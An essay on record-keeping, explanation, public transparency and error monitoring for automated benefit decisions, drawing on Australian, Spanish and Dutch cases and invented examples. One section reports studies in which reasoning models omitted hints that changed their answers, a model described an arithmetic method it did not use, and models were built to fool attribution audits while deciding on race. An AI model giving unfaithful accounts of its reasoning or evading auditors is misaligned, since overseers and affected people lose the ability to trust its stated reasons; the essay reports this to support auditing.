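A form with the right fields doesn't guarantee useful answers. Brandes made 164 defective copies of three invented records. An automatic format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including those with empty answers. Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content, as EU law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results. Still, a benefits agency could easily produce the same kind of statement by writing "income over limit" in every file.

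### From the Act to the code and back

A decision record identifies the rule the software applied. To check whether that rule has a lawful basis, an overseer needs a register that links each section of an Act to the guidance that interprets it, the business rules that carry it out, the places in the code where those rules run and the test cases that check them. Each entry should list its owner and the dates when it is valid. Staff should be able to follow the links in both directions, for example from section 14(2) to rule 112 and back.

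Building the register reveals rules with no legal source, of which Australia had many, and sections of the Act that no rule implements, but it does not reveal misreadings of the law. If a policy official misunderstands section 14(2) and links it to a rule based on the same misunderstanding, the entry looks complete. A colleague who reads the section without seeing the rule, and writes down what the section requires, is more likely to notice the error.

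Statistical models are hard to record in such a register because no section of French law corresponds to the weight that Cnaf's model gives to a child over 19 at home. But the agency can link the model as a whole to its power to check claims, the rules on which data it may use, and the tests it has run on different kinds of household. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a similar "Model and System Dossier" for American agencies, which would document each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Caputo would also require a new legal process whenever an update effectively amends the rule a model applies. For a risk score, the register could record who judged whether an update had done this, and on what evidence.

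When Parliament amends section 14, somebody searches the register for it and gets a list of rules, code, tests and standard letters to check. In Australia, this search would have found the automatic cancellation, and a reader could have compared it with the new word "may". A search by section misses changes that don't alter the section's own wording, such as when a court reinterprets "income" or Parliament redefines it in a tax Act that the housing Act refers to. The register therefore also needs entries for definitions and important judgments. However complete the list is, it only helps if someone with legal knowledge reads it.

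Before each release, testers run the new software on stored cases with known answers. These regression tests catch side effects, but only in combinations of circumstances that the testers have thought of. The faulty Australian repair of 2023 would have failed a test in which somebody in the Penalty Zone lost a demerit. To catch side effects they didn't anticipate, testers can run the old and new releases side by side on last month's real claims, without sending any letters, and examine every claim for which the results differ.

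Regression tests also miss errors in the expected answers. If both the software and the expected answer wrongly treat the woman's bonus as April income, the test passes. After a change in the law, a lawyer and a policy official should work out the expected answers from the new text before they see what the software produces.

Staff periodically replay a random sample of past decisions by running the stored inputs through the stored software and comparing the results with the stored outputs. A mismatch means the record is incomplete or somebody changed the software or its settings without recording it. A match shows only that the software is consistent, since rule 112 would calculate €2,200 every time. A caseworker should therefore also decide some of the sampled cases by hand from the Act and guidance, without seeing the software's answer.

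Random samples often miss rare faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of decisions, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one affected decision is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault that affects one decision in 500, a sample of 300 gives a 45 per cent chance, and the agency would need about 1,500 cases to reach 95 per cent. For a fault that affects one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 cases to reach the same level.

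Drawing a few cases from every type of outcome is much more efficient. Once "must" had become "may", the problem affected every automatic cancellation after a third failure. A caseworker could have found it by comparing just one of them with the Act, even if such cancellations were rare among the system's decisions.

### Explaining a decision

A record preserves what happened for anyone who may need it later, while an explanation has to make sense to a particular person now. An explanation therefore leaves out most of the record, and it can be easy to read but wrong. Legal scholars whom Brandes cites distinguish how a decision came about from why it was justified. The statement "Your income averaged €2,200" describes how the software reached its result in the woman's case. The justification would have to come from section 14(2) and the guidance, which did not support the suspension here.

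An agency can explain a decision made under written rules by listing the rules that applied. Decisions based on a model need other methods, such as *feature attribution*, which divides a score among the characteristics that produced it. This is straightforward for a logistic regression such as Cnaf's, because the model adds up the weighted characteristics. Compared with an average household, characteristic *i* contributes *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is its weight, *x*ᵢ its value in this file and *x̄*ᵢ its average value. Suppose the weight for an adult child at home were 0.4 and one household in ten had one. For a household with an adult child, the contribution would be 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.36, which raises the estimated odds of an overpayment by about 43 per cent.

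In more complex models the effect of one characteristic depends on others, and there is no single correct way to divide the score among them. Common methods run the model on many artificial variations of a case and average the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that detected these artificial cases and gave unbiased results on them. The models based real decisions on race, yet the attributions often ranked an irrelevant characteristic above it. A supplier would have to do this deliberately, but the experiment gives auditors good reason to test a model's results on real cases rather than rely on its attributions.

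A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have changed the result, such as "if you had earned €600 less in April, your payment would have continued". It is easy to understand, and anyone with access to the system can check it by running the altered case. But the agency has to choose among many true counterfactuals and may choose an unhelpful one. The woman needed to know that her payment would have continued if the agency had applied its own guidance, which a method that varies only her personal data cannot show.

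The reasons a language model writes for a decision may have little to do with what drove its output, however fluent they are. This is a risk for an agency that sends thousands of letters and is tempted to have a model write the reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length and detail are not evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones.

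*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. This was a plausible account of addition, but it did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

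These models are several generations old, and newer ones may describe their reasons better, but the problem remains in 2026. According to Caputo, a model's real reasons are in its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, and people cannot yet read them. The EDPS asks for systems that give operators a confidence score and a clear rationale. An agency using a language model should therefore test the rationale. If a summary recommends suspension because of high earnings, staff can remove the earnings from a copy of the file and run it again several times. If the model still recommends suspension, the stated reason was probably not the real one. An agency has less excuse for taking this risk with a written-rule system, because ordinary software can fill in the letter directly from the decision record.

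### What a person has a right to know

The leading European ruling on such explanations began with a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet owed her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that CK had already received enough information. She went back to court, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as C-203/22.

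An expert appointed in Vienna thought the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. In February 2025 the Court of Justice instead held that people are entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", in plain language that lets them understand which of their personal data the system used and how. Neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complicated.

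For a credit profile, the judges thought it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but they left the Austrian court to decide whether it was. If that court found a difference between the favourable score Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed and the profile that had led to the refusal, the judges also required the company to explain it.

The explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so it depends on the decision record. An agency cannot meet this standard in 2031 for a decision made in 2026 if it has lost the version of the rule or model it used. A language model's invented account of its reasoning would seem to fail the standard too. However, the right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency may argue that it does not apply where an official approved the output. A counterfactual may also satisfy the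 Court of Justice without revealing an error in the rule itself, as in the case of the woman's bonus.

### Six months of logs

More than five years passed between the Austrian and European judgments in CK's case. The EU's AI Act sets a much shorter minimum for keeping logs from "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Under the 2024 text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article gives a minimum list of contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It does not expressly require a benefits agency to log the rule version, the legal power or a reviewer's reasons.

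Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change this period. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* page gives the same minimum for companies that provide the systems. These duties are not yet in force for benefits software, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. That amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their existing systems into compliance, unless a significant change in design brings those systems under the Act sooner.

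Six months would have been far too short a time to keep logs in Australia. The staff who checked the program noticed the effects of the first coding error 39 months after IT staff found it. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would by then have lost those from the first 33 months. Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations about 17 months after the law changed, when logs from the first 11 months would have been gone. The six-month minimum would have covered only the faulty repair, which ran for six months, and the agency would have lost the logs of the earliest cases if it had started investigating a few weeks late.

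The logging duty would probably not have covered that software anyway. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. They include some expert systems that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, so a system can count as AI without being statistical.

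The guidelines also exclude certain uses of linear and logistic regression in optimisation, which leaves it unclear whether a risk score like Cnaf's is excluded. One reason they give for excluding a method is that people have used it for many years. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, calls this reasoning bizarre and says that a system's age should be irrelevant. The objection is strong for record-keeping. The Australian system had only written rules, and it was in old software that staff could no longer explain what had happened. National law would have to cover the systems that the guidelines exclude.

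### Privacy, storage and staff time

The strongest reason to delete records early is privacy. A decision record can contain a person's income, rent, health and relationships, often with details about others in the household. Every extra year of storage increases the damage that a leak or an improper search could do. An agency can reduce the risk by storing only the data that the rule used, storing names separately, and logging every time an official opens a record. The law-to-code register, old software and invented test cases need no personal data, so the agency can keep them indefinitely.

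But deletion can hurt the people whose privacy it protects. In Australia, people who wanted further compensation had to find old records to support their claims. Keeping records for six years would have covered the delays there, including the time the department took to start paying compensation. Elsewhere, the right period depends on the time limits for appeals and claims. An agency should suspend deletion for everyone affected as soon as it suspects a fault, since most of them will not know they have a claim.

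Storage space is a weak reason not to keep text records. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reports that about 194,670 people had suspended payments in the last quarter of 2024. One record per person would take up about 4 gigabytes, even at 20 kilobytes each, which is many times the length of the table above. Scanned documents, recorded phone calls and copies of large models need much more space, but an agency can store one copy of a model for all the decisions that model influenced.

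This work mainly requires staff time. If it took one day to trace each of the 368 Australian rules that Deloitte examined, one person would need more than a year and a half to complete the register. A caseworker who takes an hour to decide an old case by hand would need most of a year for 1,500 cases. The work takes less time when staff write each register entry along with the rule, and when they choose which old cases to replay by type of outcome.

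Caputo warns that well-meant procedures accumulate until they make government slower and harder to understand. He gives the example of an American agency that took three years, handled 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to change one number in an air-pollution standard. A duty to write long reasons for every housing decision could have the same effect. Software can automatically store most of the record in the table (the inputs, version and output), so officials need to add reasons only where they exercise judgement.

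People may also behave differently when they know others will read what they write. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which most who reported changes from record-keeping thought them positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. An auditor who reads only the record cannot detect this, because a well-constructed false record looks the same as a true one, so the auditor needs a second source that the agency does not control. In the woman's case, the auditor could confirm her earnings from the tax authority's own copy of the file it sent on 4 May, and could confirm what the agency told her at the time from the letter she received.

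## What the public is shown, and whether it reveals change over time

Decision records contain personal data, so most people outside an agency never see them and have to rely on what governments publish about their systems, chiefly register entries, impact assessments, source code and statistics. Governments designed most of these to tell people that a system exists and roughly how it works. People monitoring a system over time also need to know whether it has changed and, separately, whether its results have. A new version may produce the same decisions as the old one, and an unchanged version may start refusing more people because the mix of claimants has shifted.

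### Registers that list systems

In the United Kingdom, register entries follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template the government introduced in November 2021 and later made compulsory for central government. The duty covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect it, according to the government guide *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. Each record opens with a few sentences for general readers. A longer part, for journalists, campaigners and other specialists, gives the responsible official's post, any supplier, the type of model, its data, test results, risks and impact assessments. Most teams that already have the information need three to five hours to write a record, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023).

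Specialists are probably the most important readers of open records. The Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* reports that when officials consulted members of the public, people liked the idea of open records but did not necessarily expect to look them up, and wanted experts to examine them on their behalf.

The register contained 59 records when that account appeared and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. By the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year. The register is therefore complete only against the departments' own list, which can't include tools nobody recognised. The target also left out the separate public bodies attached to departments, although many of them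 have a duty to publish. English councils have no such duty, though some publish records.

In 2024, the guidance recommended that teams review their records every few months. An archive keeps dated earlier versions, so a reader could compare two of them and discover that an agency had replaced its model, but only if the team had updated the record. The central team checks that a new record is complete and readable, but does not check the tool itself. Readers of the repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, can search by date of publication and by phase, including "retired", but not by the date of the last change.

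The register is less useful for following results. The guidance shows officials how to fill in the template by describing an invented council that uses software to allocate school places. The council counts how often staff override the software and how many appeals succeed, but its sample record contains neither number. The record does link to graphs of one fairness measure before and after the software was introduced, which is closer to what an outside observer needs. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service announced a plan in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* to assess whether existing records achieve their purpose.

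The Dutch register is much larger. On 5 June 2026 it contained 1,450 descriptions, 40 per cent more than in the previous July, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Of these, 41 concerned high-risk AI systems and 653 concerned "impactful algorithms". Coverage is uneven. Eleven of the twelve provinces had published something, but only two of the 25 regional health services had. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while the city of Zwolle had joined the register but published none. Readers can see this gap on the dashboard, but they can't tell whether Zwolle uses no algorithms or has not described them yet.

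Some of the largest government users of algorithms have been slow to register them. According to a 2025 paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the tax administration had 84 impactful algorithms and had published 35 descriptions. It planned to finish that year, and the benefits service was due to follow in 2026. The social affairs ministry pointed out in a letter archived by berthub.eu that registration requires scarce IT staff who are also needed to modernise old systems. In another Tweede Kamer paper, the government said it had asked its own audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

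Each entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives the system's status and the date of the last change. For example, the health inspectorate has an entry for software that helps it decide which new care providers to look at first, and the last change is dated 16 April 2026, at 8:38. The time of day suggests that this is when somebody edited the page. The date alone does not show whether the inspectorate had changed its decision tree or corrected a spelling mistake.

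The European Union plans a database for high-risk AI systems. Annex VIII of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to enter a system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and whether it is still on the market, and to keep the entry up to date. Public authorities that use the system add summaries of their impact assessments. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. The Annex does not require error rates or numbers of decisions. The high-risk rules for benefits software are not yet in force, so it is too early to measure how complete or current the entries for that software are.

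American federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses each year, under a 2022 law and White House guidance. Readers can compare editions to see whether a system has been added, moved from trial to regular use, or retired, though a change made between editions may not be visible until the next one. The guidance excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so the Australian penalty system would not have appeared in such an inventory.

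### Forecasts and statements

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that scores a planned system's likely effects and assigns the system to one of four levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. The Open Government Partnership notes that departments must publish the assessment before they deploy the system. Departments must also revise it after major changes, so a reader who returns to the page might learn that a department has started using the system for something new.

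But most of the answers are predictions. If a department wrote in 2024 that wrong refusals would be rare and easy to reverse, the same answer could still be posted in 2026 after thousands of wrong refusals. Under the federal directive, departments must also publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are. Regularly published figures on the same measures would let readers compare the predictions with what happened.

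Since February 2025, Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. A year later, University of Sydney researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little information, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). An agency can also rewrite its statement without drawing attention to the change. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes an external project whose software tracks such changes by saving copies of the statements and comparing their wording. Other researchers have long used this method on companies' privacy policies. It cannot detect a change to an agency's system if the agency leaves its statement the same.

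### Source code and the BOSCO case

Spain uses software called BOSCO to check whether people qualify for the *bono social*, an electricity discount for vulnerable consumers. Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public bodies, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results in 2019, but not to the code. Two courts ruled against Civio, in 2021 and 2024. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings and held that the government should provide the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025).

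The government relied on intellectual property and public security. On the first, the judges accepted that the state owned the copyright but held that a mere risk of unauthorised use could not override the right of access. Copyright's purpose of rewarding creators and letting them recover their investment carries less weight when a public body has built software to carry out the law and does not compete in a market. The judges suggested conditions to reduce the risk, such as a ban on passing the code on, a signed promise of limited use or a duty of confidentiality.

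A ministry IT official had warned that attackers who studied the code might reach data on disability and gender-based violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that disclosure makes any application's weaknesses more serious. The Tribunal Supremo did not dispute the risk, but objected that the lower courts had never weighed it against the public interest. It added that if a risk common to all software were enough to refuse access, the right of access would not cover any government code. According to Civio, the judges also thought that agencies can generally foresee such risks and design for them, and that independent scrutiny can reveal unnoticed weaknesses.

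The public interest was strong because BOSCO itself determines the outcome. An official who refuses a claim gives reasons, but the reasons for an automated refusal are in the parameters programmers put into the code. The judges also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check that such software works properly. Civio told them it had found errors in refusals to widows, and that the software required large families to give a form of consent that the law did not require.

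An expert can use code to check whether one version of the software follows the law. But Civio's request took seven years, and a single copy cannot show what changed before or after it was made. An agency could fix the second problem by publishing the code with its full change history, which programmers' tools already record, so that readers could see the date of every edit. Like the code Cnaf published, the history would still not show results, such as how many widows BOSCO refused last month.

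### Statistics that missed the faults

Australia's employment department published quarterly statistics on job-seeker penalties while the flaws in the Targeted Compliance Framework stayed hidden. The statistics mainly counted events such as suspensions, demerits and financial penalties, so readers could not detect the most serious legal error from them. In April 2022, the legal wording on cancellations changed from "must" to "may", but the software carried on as before. This made the cancellations unlawful without giving any reason to expect more of them, so a chart of the totals would not have exposed the problem.

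Other figures could have raised the question because the law itself set their expected values.

| Fault | Missing figure | Lawful value | Likely value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stayed in the Penalty Zone too long | People still there after three months without a failure | 0 | Above 0 |
| Nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate | Third failures without a reasonable excuse where an official decided against cancelling | Above 0 in most quarters | 0 in every quarter |
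| People had too little time to reconnect | Shortest time between the notice to reconnect and cancellation | 28 days | 26 days |
| Cancellations continued after the order to stop | Cancellations on that ground since the order | 0 | 45 by December 2024 |

The software made 985 cancellations for third failures in about 27 months, or roughly 110 a quarter. If officials with a real choice would have spared one person in 20, and the cases were independent, the chance of a quarter with no exceptions would have been 0.95^110, or about 0.4 per cent. If they would have spared only one in 100, the chance of no exceptions in all 985 cases would have been about 0.005 per cent.

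The department probably would not have thought to publish that figure, since it believed the law made cancellation automatic. Somebody therefore has to choose the statistics by reading the Act. Wherever the Act says an official "may" do something, the agency should publish how often officials did it and how often they decided not to. If the department had tried to report the second number in 2022, its staff would have found that the software had nowhere to record it.

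### What a running disclosure could look like

A short monthly page could cover changes in software, law and results, which no single figure does. Here is a sample for the invented housing allowance. For one month, the software wrongly counted one-off bonuses as income. The agency publishes each month's page on the tenth of the following month.

| Item | Edition for July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Version history | Release 8.4 from 2 March; release 8.5 from 20 July, which spreads one-off bonuses over twelve months |
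| Last legal check | Rule 112: 16 July. Other income rules: 12 January, before the guidance changed on 1 April |
| Decisions this month | 8,400 awards and renewals; 2,100 refusals; 1,150 suspensions |
| Reversals, by month of original decision | February: 1,080 suspensions, 95 appeals decided, 19 reversed. May: 1,620 suspensions, 210 appeals decided, 126 reversed |
| Results by group | Suspended in May: 3.1 per cent of tenants with variable earnings, 1.2 per cent of others |
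| Pauses | Suspensions under rule 112 stopped from 8 to 20 July |
| Known faults | Bonuses counted in full in one month. Found 6 July, repaired 20 July. About 340 people may have lost money; agency to write to all of them by 31 August |

The dates would have been useful before the results were. The April edition, published on 10 May, would have shown that nobody had checked the income rules since January, although the guidance had changed on 1 April. A tenants' adviser could have asked about this two days before the agency wrote to the woman with the bonus. The rise in successful appeals, from 20 per cent for February's suspensions to 60 per cent for May's, would have confirmed the problem later. The next section, which covers statistical alarms, discusses how large such a rise must be to be meaningful.

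The table groups reversals by the month of the original decision because tenants have 60 days to appeal. If the agency divided July's reversals by July's suspensions, it would be comparing different sets of people. It should also publish the number of appeals, since ten reversals out of ten appeals may mean hundreds of other tenants did not know they could object. Old editions must stay online, with dated corrections, or readers can't tell a change in results from a change in the counting method.

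Results by group may be the hardest entry to produce. The Dutch interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) responds to a study of agencies that use software to select files for checking. The study was too limited to represent all agencies, but those it covered had taken only first steps towards regular testing for discrimination. They also said they do not keep or share the selections. This prevents a selection from staying on someone's record for years, but an agency that discards selections without first counting them can never publish how often it selected each group.

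The same study found that some agencies may not recognise their own software as risk selection, and that their letters do not mention the software's role in a case. People who don't know that software selected them are unlikely to look for its monthly page, so every decision letter should link to it.

Most of the counts can come from the decision records, so the monthly work is mainly checking them and writing the entries on law and faults. Managers may be tempted to relabel known faults, as they may be with emergency fixes, so an auditor should compare the public page with the internal defect register.

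### Objections to publishing more

Fraudsters could use some of this information. If an agency reveals that it never checks bonuses below €500, people may start to report their wages as bonuses of €499. This is a good reason to withhold thresholds for checks and some details of fraud models, but not eligibility rules, because a person who arranges to meet a lawful condition does qualify. Dates of legal checks, reversal rates and lists of pauses would help fraudsters very little. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* similarly advises teams to limit technical detail about fraud tools while still describing how staff use them in decisions.

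The agency can publish a fault such as a miscounted bonus at once, because knowing about it does not help a hacker. It should publish a weakness that would let an intruder into the database only after repairing it. In the same guidance, British officials call obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and think that if a record at this level of detail creates a danger, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway.

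Published figures can identify people when groups are small. Suppose a page reports twelve suspensions in one village, eleven of them among tenants without a disability. Neighbours may work out who the twelfth person is. Hiding the number for disabled tenants does not help, because anyone can subtract eleven from twelve. The agency has to hide a second number, combine villages or publish the breakdown once a year. Subtracting one month's running total from the next can expose people in the same way, so someone should check each new edition against the old ones.

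Trade secrets are a harder problem when a company owns the software. The Spanish judges gave copyright less weight because the state had built BOSCO itself, so their reasoning is less useful against a private supplier. But the number of successful appeals is a fact about public administration, and publishing it reveals nothing about how a supplier wrote its program. Agencies have the most bargaining power before they buy, so the contract should give them the right to publish results, version dates and known faults, and give auditors full access.

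Tiered access deals with much of what remains. Everyone would see the monthly page and the eligibility rules. Approved researchers could study individual cases, with names removed, on the agency's secure computers and read code under conditions like those the Spanish judges proposed. Auditors and courts would see everything, including fraud thresholds. Confidentiality should cover the code and the data but not the conclusions, since a researcher who finds that software wrongly refuses widows must be free to tell them. Because agencies might use the closed tiers to hide embarrassing material, they should publicly list what they have withheld, from whom and why. The British guidance already recommends publishing a record with gaps, and brief reasons for them, over publishing no record.

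In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and understand it without having the power to change it. An institution can also use disclosure to hide something, for example by releasing so much material that nobody finds the important part. They add that systems change over time, so what people see at one moment may not be true later.

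A running disclosure addresses the point about time fairly well if the agency keeps every edition, but it only partly addresses the point about understanding. A reader of the April edition could see that a legal check was overdue without understanding code, but would need a lawyer or an experienced adviser to work out that this might affect bonuses. Most tenants will depend on advice centres, journalists and researchers for this, and those groups need money and time. Ananny and Crawford are right about power. The adviser who noticed the overdue check in May could write to the agency, but publication alone would not oblige anyone to reply or to stop the letters.

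## Detecting slow changes in error rates

In the invented housing allowance, tenants won 19 of 95 appeals against February's suspensions and 126 of 210 against May's. With this many appeals, chance rarely separates two equal success rates by more than about twelve percentage points, so the 40-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A system that gets worse slowly gives a much weaker signal. If the success rate had risen only from 20 to 25 per cent, nobody could have told from these appeals alone whether a fault was growing.

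A slow change in error rates does not show in any single case. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore assign the task of detecting drift and unfairness between groups to people who watch combined figures over days or weeks, rather than to those who correct individual outputs.

### What can change

Suppose a national benefits agency's software refuses 50,000 claims a month. The software can make more errors when its inputs change, for instance when factory closures bring in many claims with redundancy pay. To detect such changes, the agency can automatically compare claimants' ages, incomes and household types each month with those of a reference month. This comparison covers every claim and takes little staff time, but a change in inputs need not cause errors. If the rule on redundancy pay is correct, applying it to more claims does not raise the error rate.

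A change in the relation between inputs and right answers, which statisticians call concept drift, is harder to notice. In a fraud model, having an adult child at home might predict overpayments only because one question on a form confuses such families. Once the agency rewrites the question, these families start to report correctly. Their files look the same as before, so the model keeps flagging them, and comparing inputs would not reveal the problem.

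Outcomes, such as the share of claims refused, are easy to count but hard to interpret. Refusals may rise because more ineligible people apply. They can also stay level while the software gets worse, if wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances increase by the same number.

The law can also change overnight, as it did in Australia when "must" became "may". Such a change can make previously correct answers wrong without affecting any of these figures.

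### Deciding a sample again

An agency cannot calculate the error rate by automatically counting records in its database, because the database contains the software's decisions but not the correct ones. Appeals supply some correct decisions, but only for people who objected. To estimate the error rate among all refusals, the agency has to select refusals at random, each with the same chance of selection, and ask careful people to decide them again.

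As with replayed decisions, these officials should not see the software's answer, or its business rules either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman similarly wants testing to start from the legislation and continue for as long as a system runs. If the file lacks a fact that matters, the official will have to phone the claimant. If two officials disagree, a third can settle the case.

The officials' standards can also change over time. If a new team leader reads the rules more generously, measured errors will rise even though the software has not changed. To check for this, the agency can mix a few dozen cases from earlier months into each batch. If officials now decide those cases differently, their standards have changed.

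Suppose the agency re-decides a sample of 400 refusals each month. At an hour per case, this takes nearly three full-time staff, or twice as many if two people decide every case. If a fault raises the share of wrong refusals from 2 to 3 per cent, the average number of errors in the sample rises from 8 to 12. Because samples vary, about one month in seven at the higher rate will still produce 8 errors or fewer, and a manager who looks only at the latest figure may conclude that nothing has changed.

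### Two kinds of alarm

A *control chart* is a graph of monthly results with a limit that they should rarely cross by chance. The American physicist Walter Shewhart devised it for factories in the 1920s. The limit is usually three standard deviations above the normal level. For a sample of *n* cases and an error rate *p*, the expected number of errors is *np* and the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Here these are 8 and 2.8, so the limit is 16.4 and 17 or more errors trigger an alarm.

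If the error rate stays at 2 per cent, a monthly sample has a 0.34 per cent chance of containing the 17 or more errors that trigger the alarm, which means about one false alarm every 25 years. If the rate has risen to 3 per cent, the chance is still only 9.8 per cent a month. The alarm then takes ten months on average, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it will not be triggered in the first 22 months.

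The chart is slow because each month starts afresh. Five consecutive months with 13 errors would be strong evidence of a change, yet none of them would trigger the alarm. A *cumulative sum*, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the evidence forward:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + X(t) − k)

X(t) is the number of errors in month *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the agency subtracts every month. S starts at zero and never falls below it, and the alarm sounds when S reaches a limit, *h*. Suppose *k* is 10, halfway between the 8 errors of a normal month and the 12 of a bad one. S then tends to fall back to zero while the system is working normally and to rise by about 2 a month after the fault. With *h* = 10, the first six months after the fault might look like this.

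| Month | Errors in 400 cases | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 14 (alarm) |

No month came close to 17 errors, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. The sum also helps date the fault, because the change probably began soon after S was last at zero. Staff can then look for a software release or an amendment from around that time.

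Over many such runs, the two alarms compare as follows.

| | Alarm at 17 errors | Cumulative sum, *k* = 10, *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms at 2 per cent | 25 years | 30 years |
| Average delay after a rise to 3 per cent | 10.2 months | 5.5 months |
| Extra wrongful refusals before the alarm | About 5,100 | About 2,700 |

The last row is based on the agency's 50,000 refusals a month, of which one percentage point is 500 people. The choice of formula therefore determines whether about 2,400 people lose their benefit before anyone looks for the cause. The cumulative sum uses the same 400 files and gives slightly fewer false alarms.

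An agency can also accept more false alarms. If the control chart raised an alarm at 14 errors, the average delay would drop to about three months and the extra refusals to about 1,600, but there would be one false alarm every two and a half years. This seems worthwhile when a false alarm leads only to a few weeks of investigation. The convention of three standard deviations comes from factories, where stopping a production line unnecessarily is expensive. An agency should set its own limit by weighing the work that false alarms create against the harm from slower detection.

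Checking more files also speeds up detection. With 1,600 files a month and the limit still at three standard deviations, the control chart would detect the change in about two months. This would require eleven staff instead of three, but about 4,000 fewer people would be wrongly refused.

These delays apply to a sudden rise. If the rate climbs from 2 to 3 per cent over a year, both alarms take longer because each early month adds little evidence, although fewer people are wrongly refused in those months than after a sudden rise. Both methods also compare the system only with its own past, so the alarms are designed not to go off for the 1,000 people a month it was already wrongly refusing at the old rate.

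### Small groups and empty samples

Suppose the fault affects only seasonal workers, who make up 5 per cent of refusals. Their error rate jumps from 2 to 10 per cent, so 250 of them are wrongly refused benefit each month instead of 50. The overall error rate rises only from 2 to 2.4 per cent. A random sample of 400 contains about 20 seasonal workers, with two errors among them in a typical month. The control chart would take between four and five years on average to signal the change.

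*Stratified sampling* means drawing a fixed number of cases from each group. If the agency takes 200 of its 400 files from seasonal workers and 200 from everyone else, it should expect 4 errors among seasonal workers at the old rate and 20 at the new one. A separate chart for seasonal workers, with an alarm set at 10 errors, would have a more than 99 per cent chance of triggering the alarm in the first month.

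The agency can still calculate the overall rate by weighting the two results at 5 and 95 per cent. Its estimate for everyone else becomes less precise, because it uses 200 files instead of about 380. Each extra chart also adds false alarms. If each of twenty charts gives a false alarm once every 25 years, the agency will get one about every 15 months. The agency has to choose the groups beforehand, so stratification does little to protect a group that nobody has thought of.

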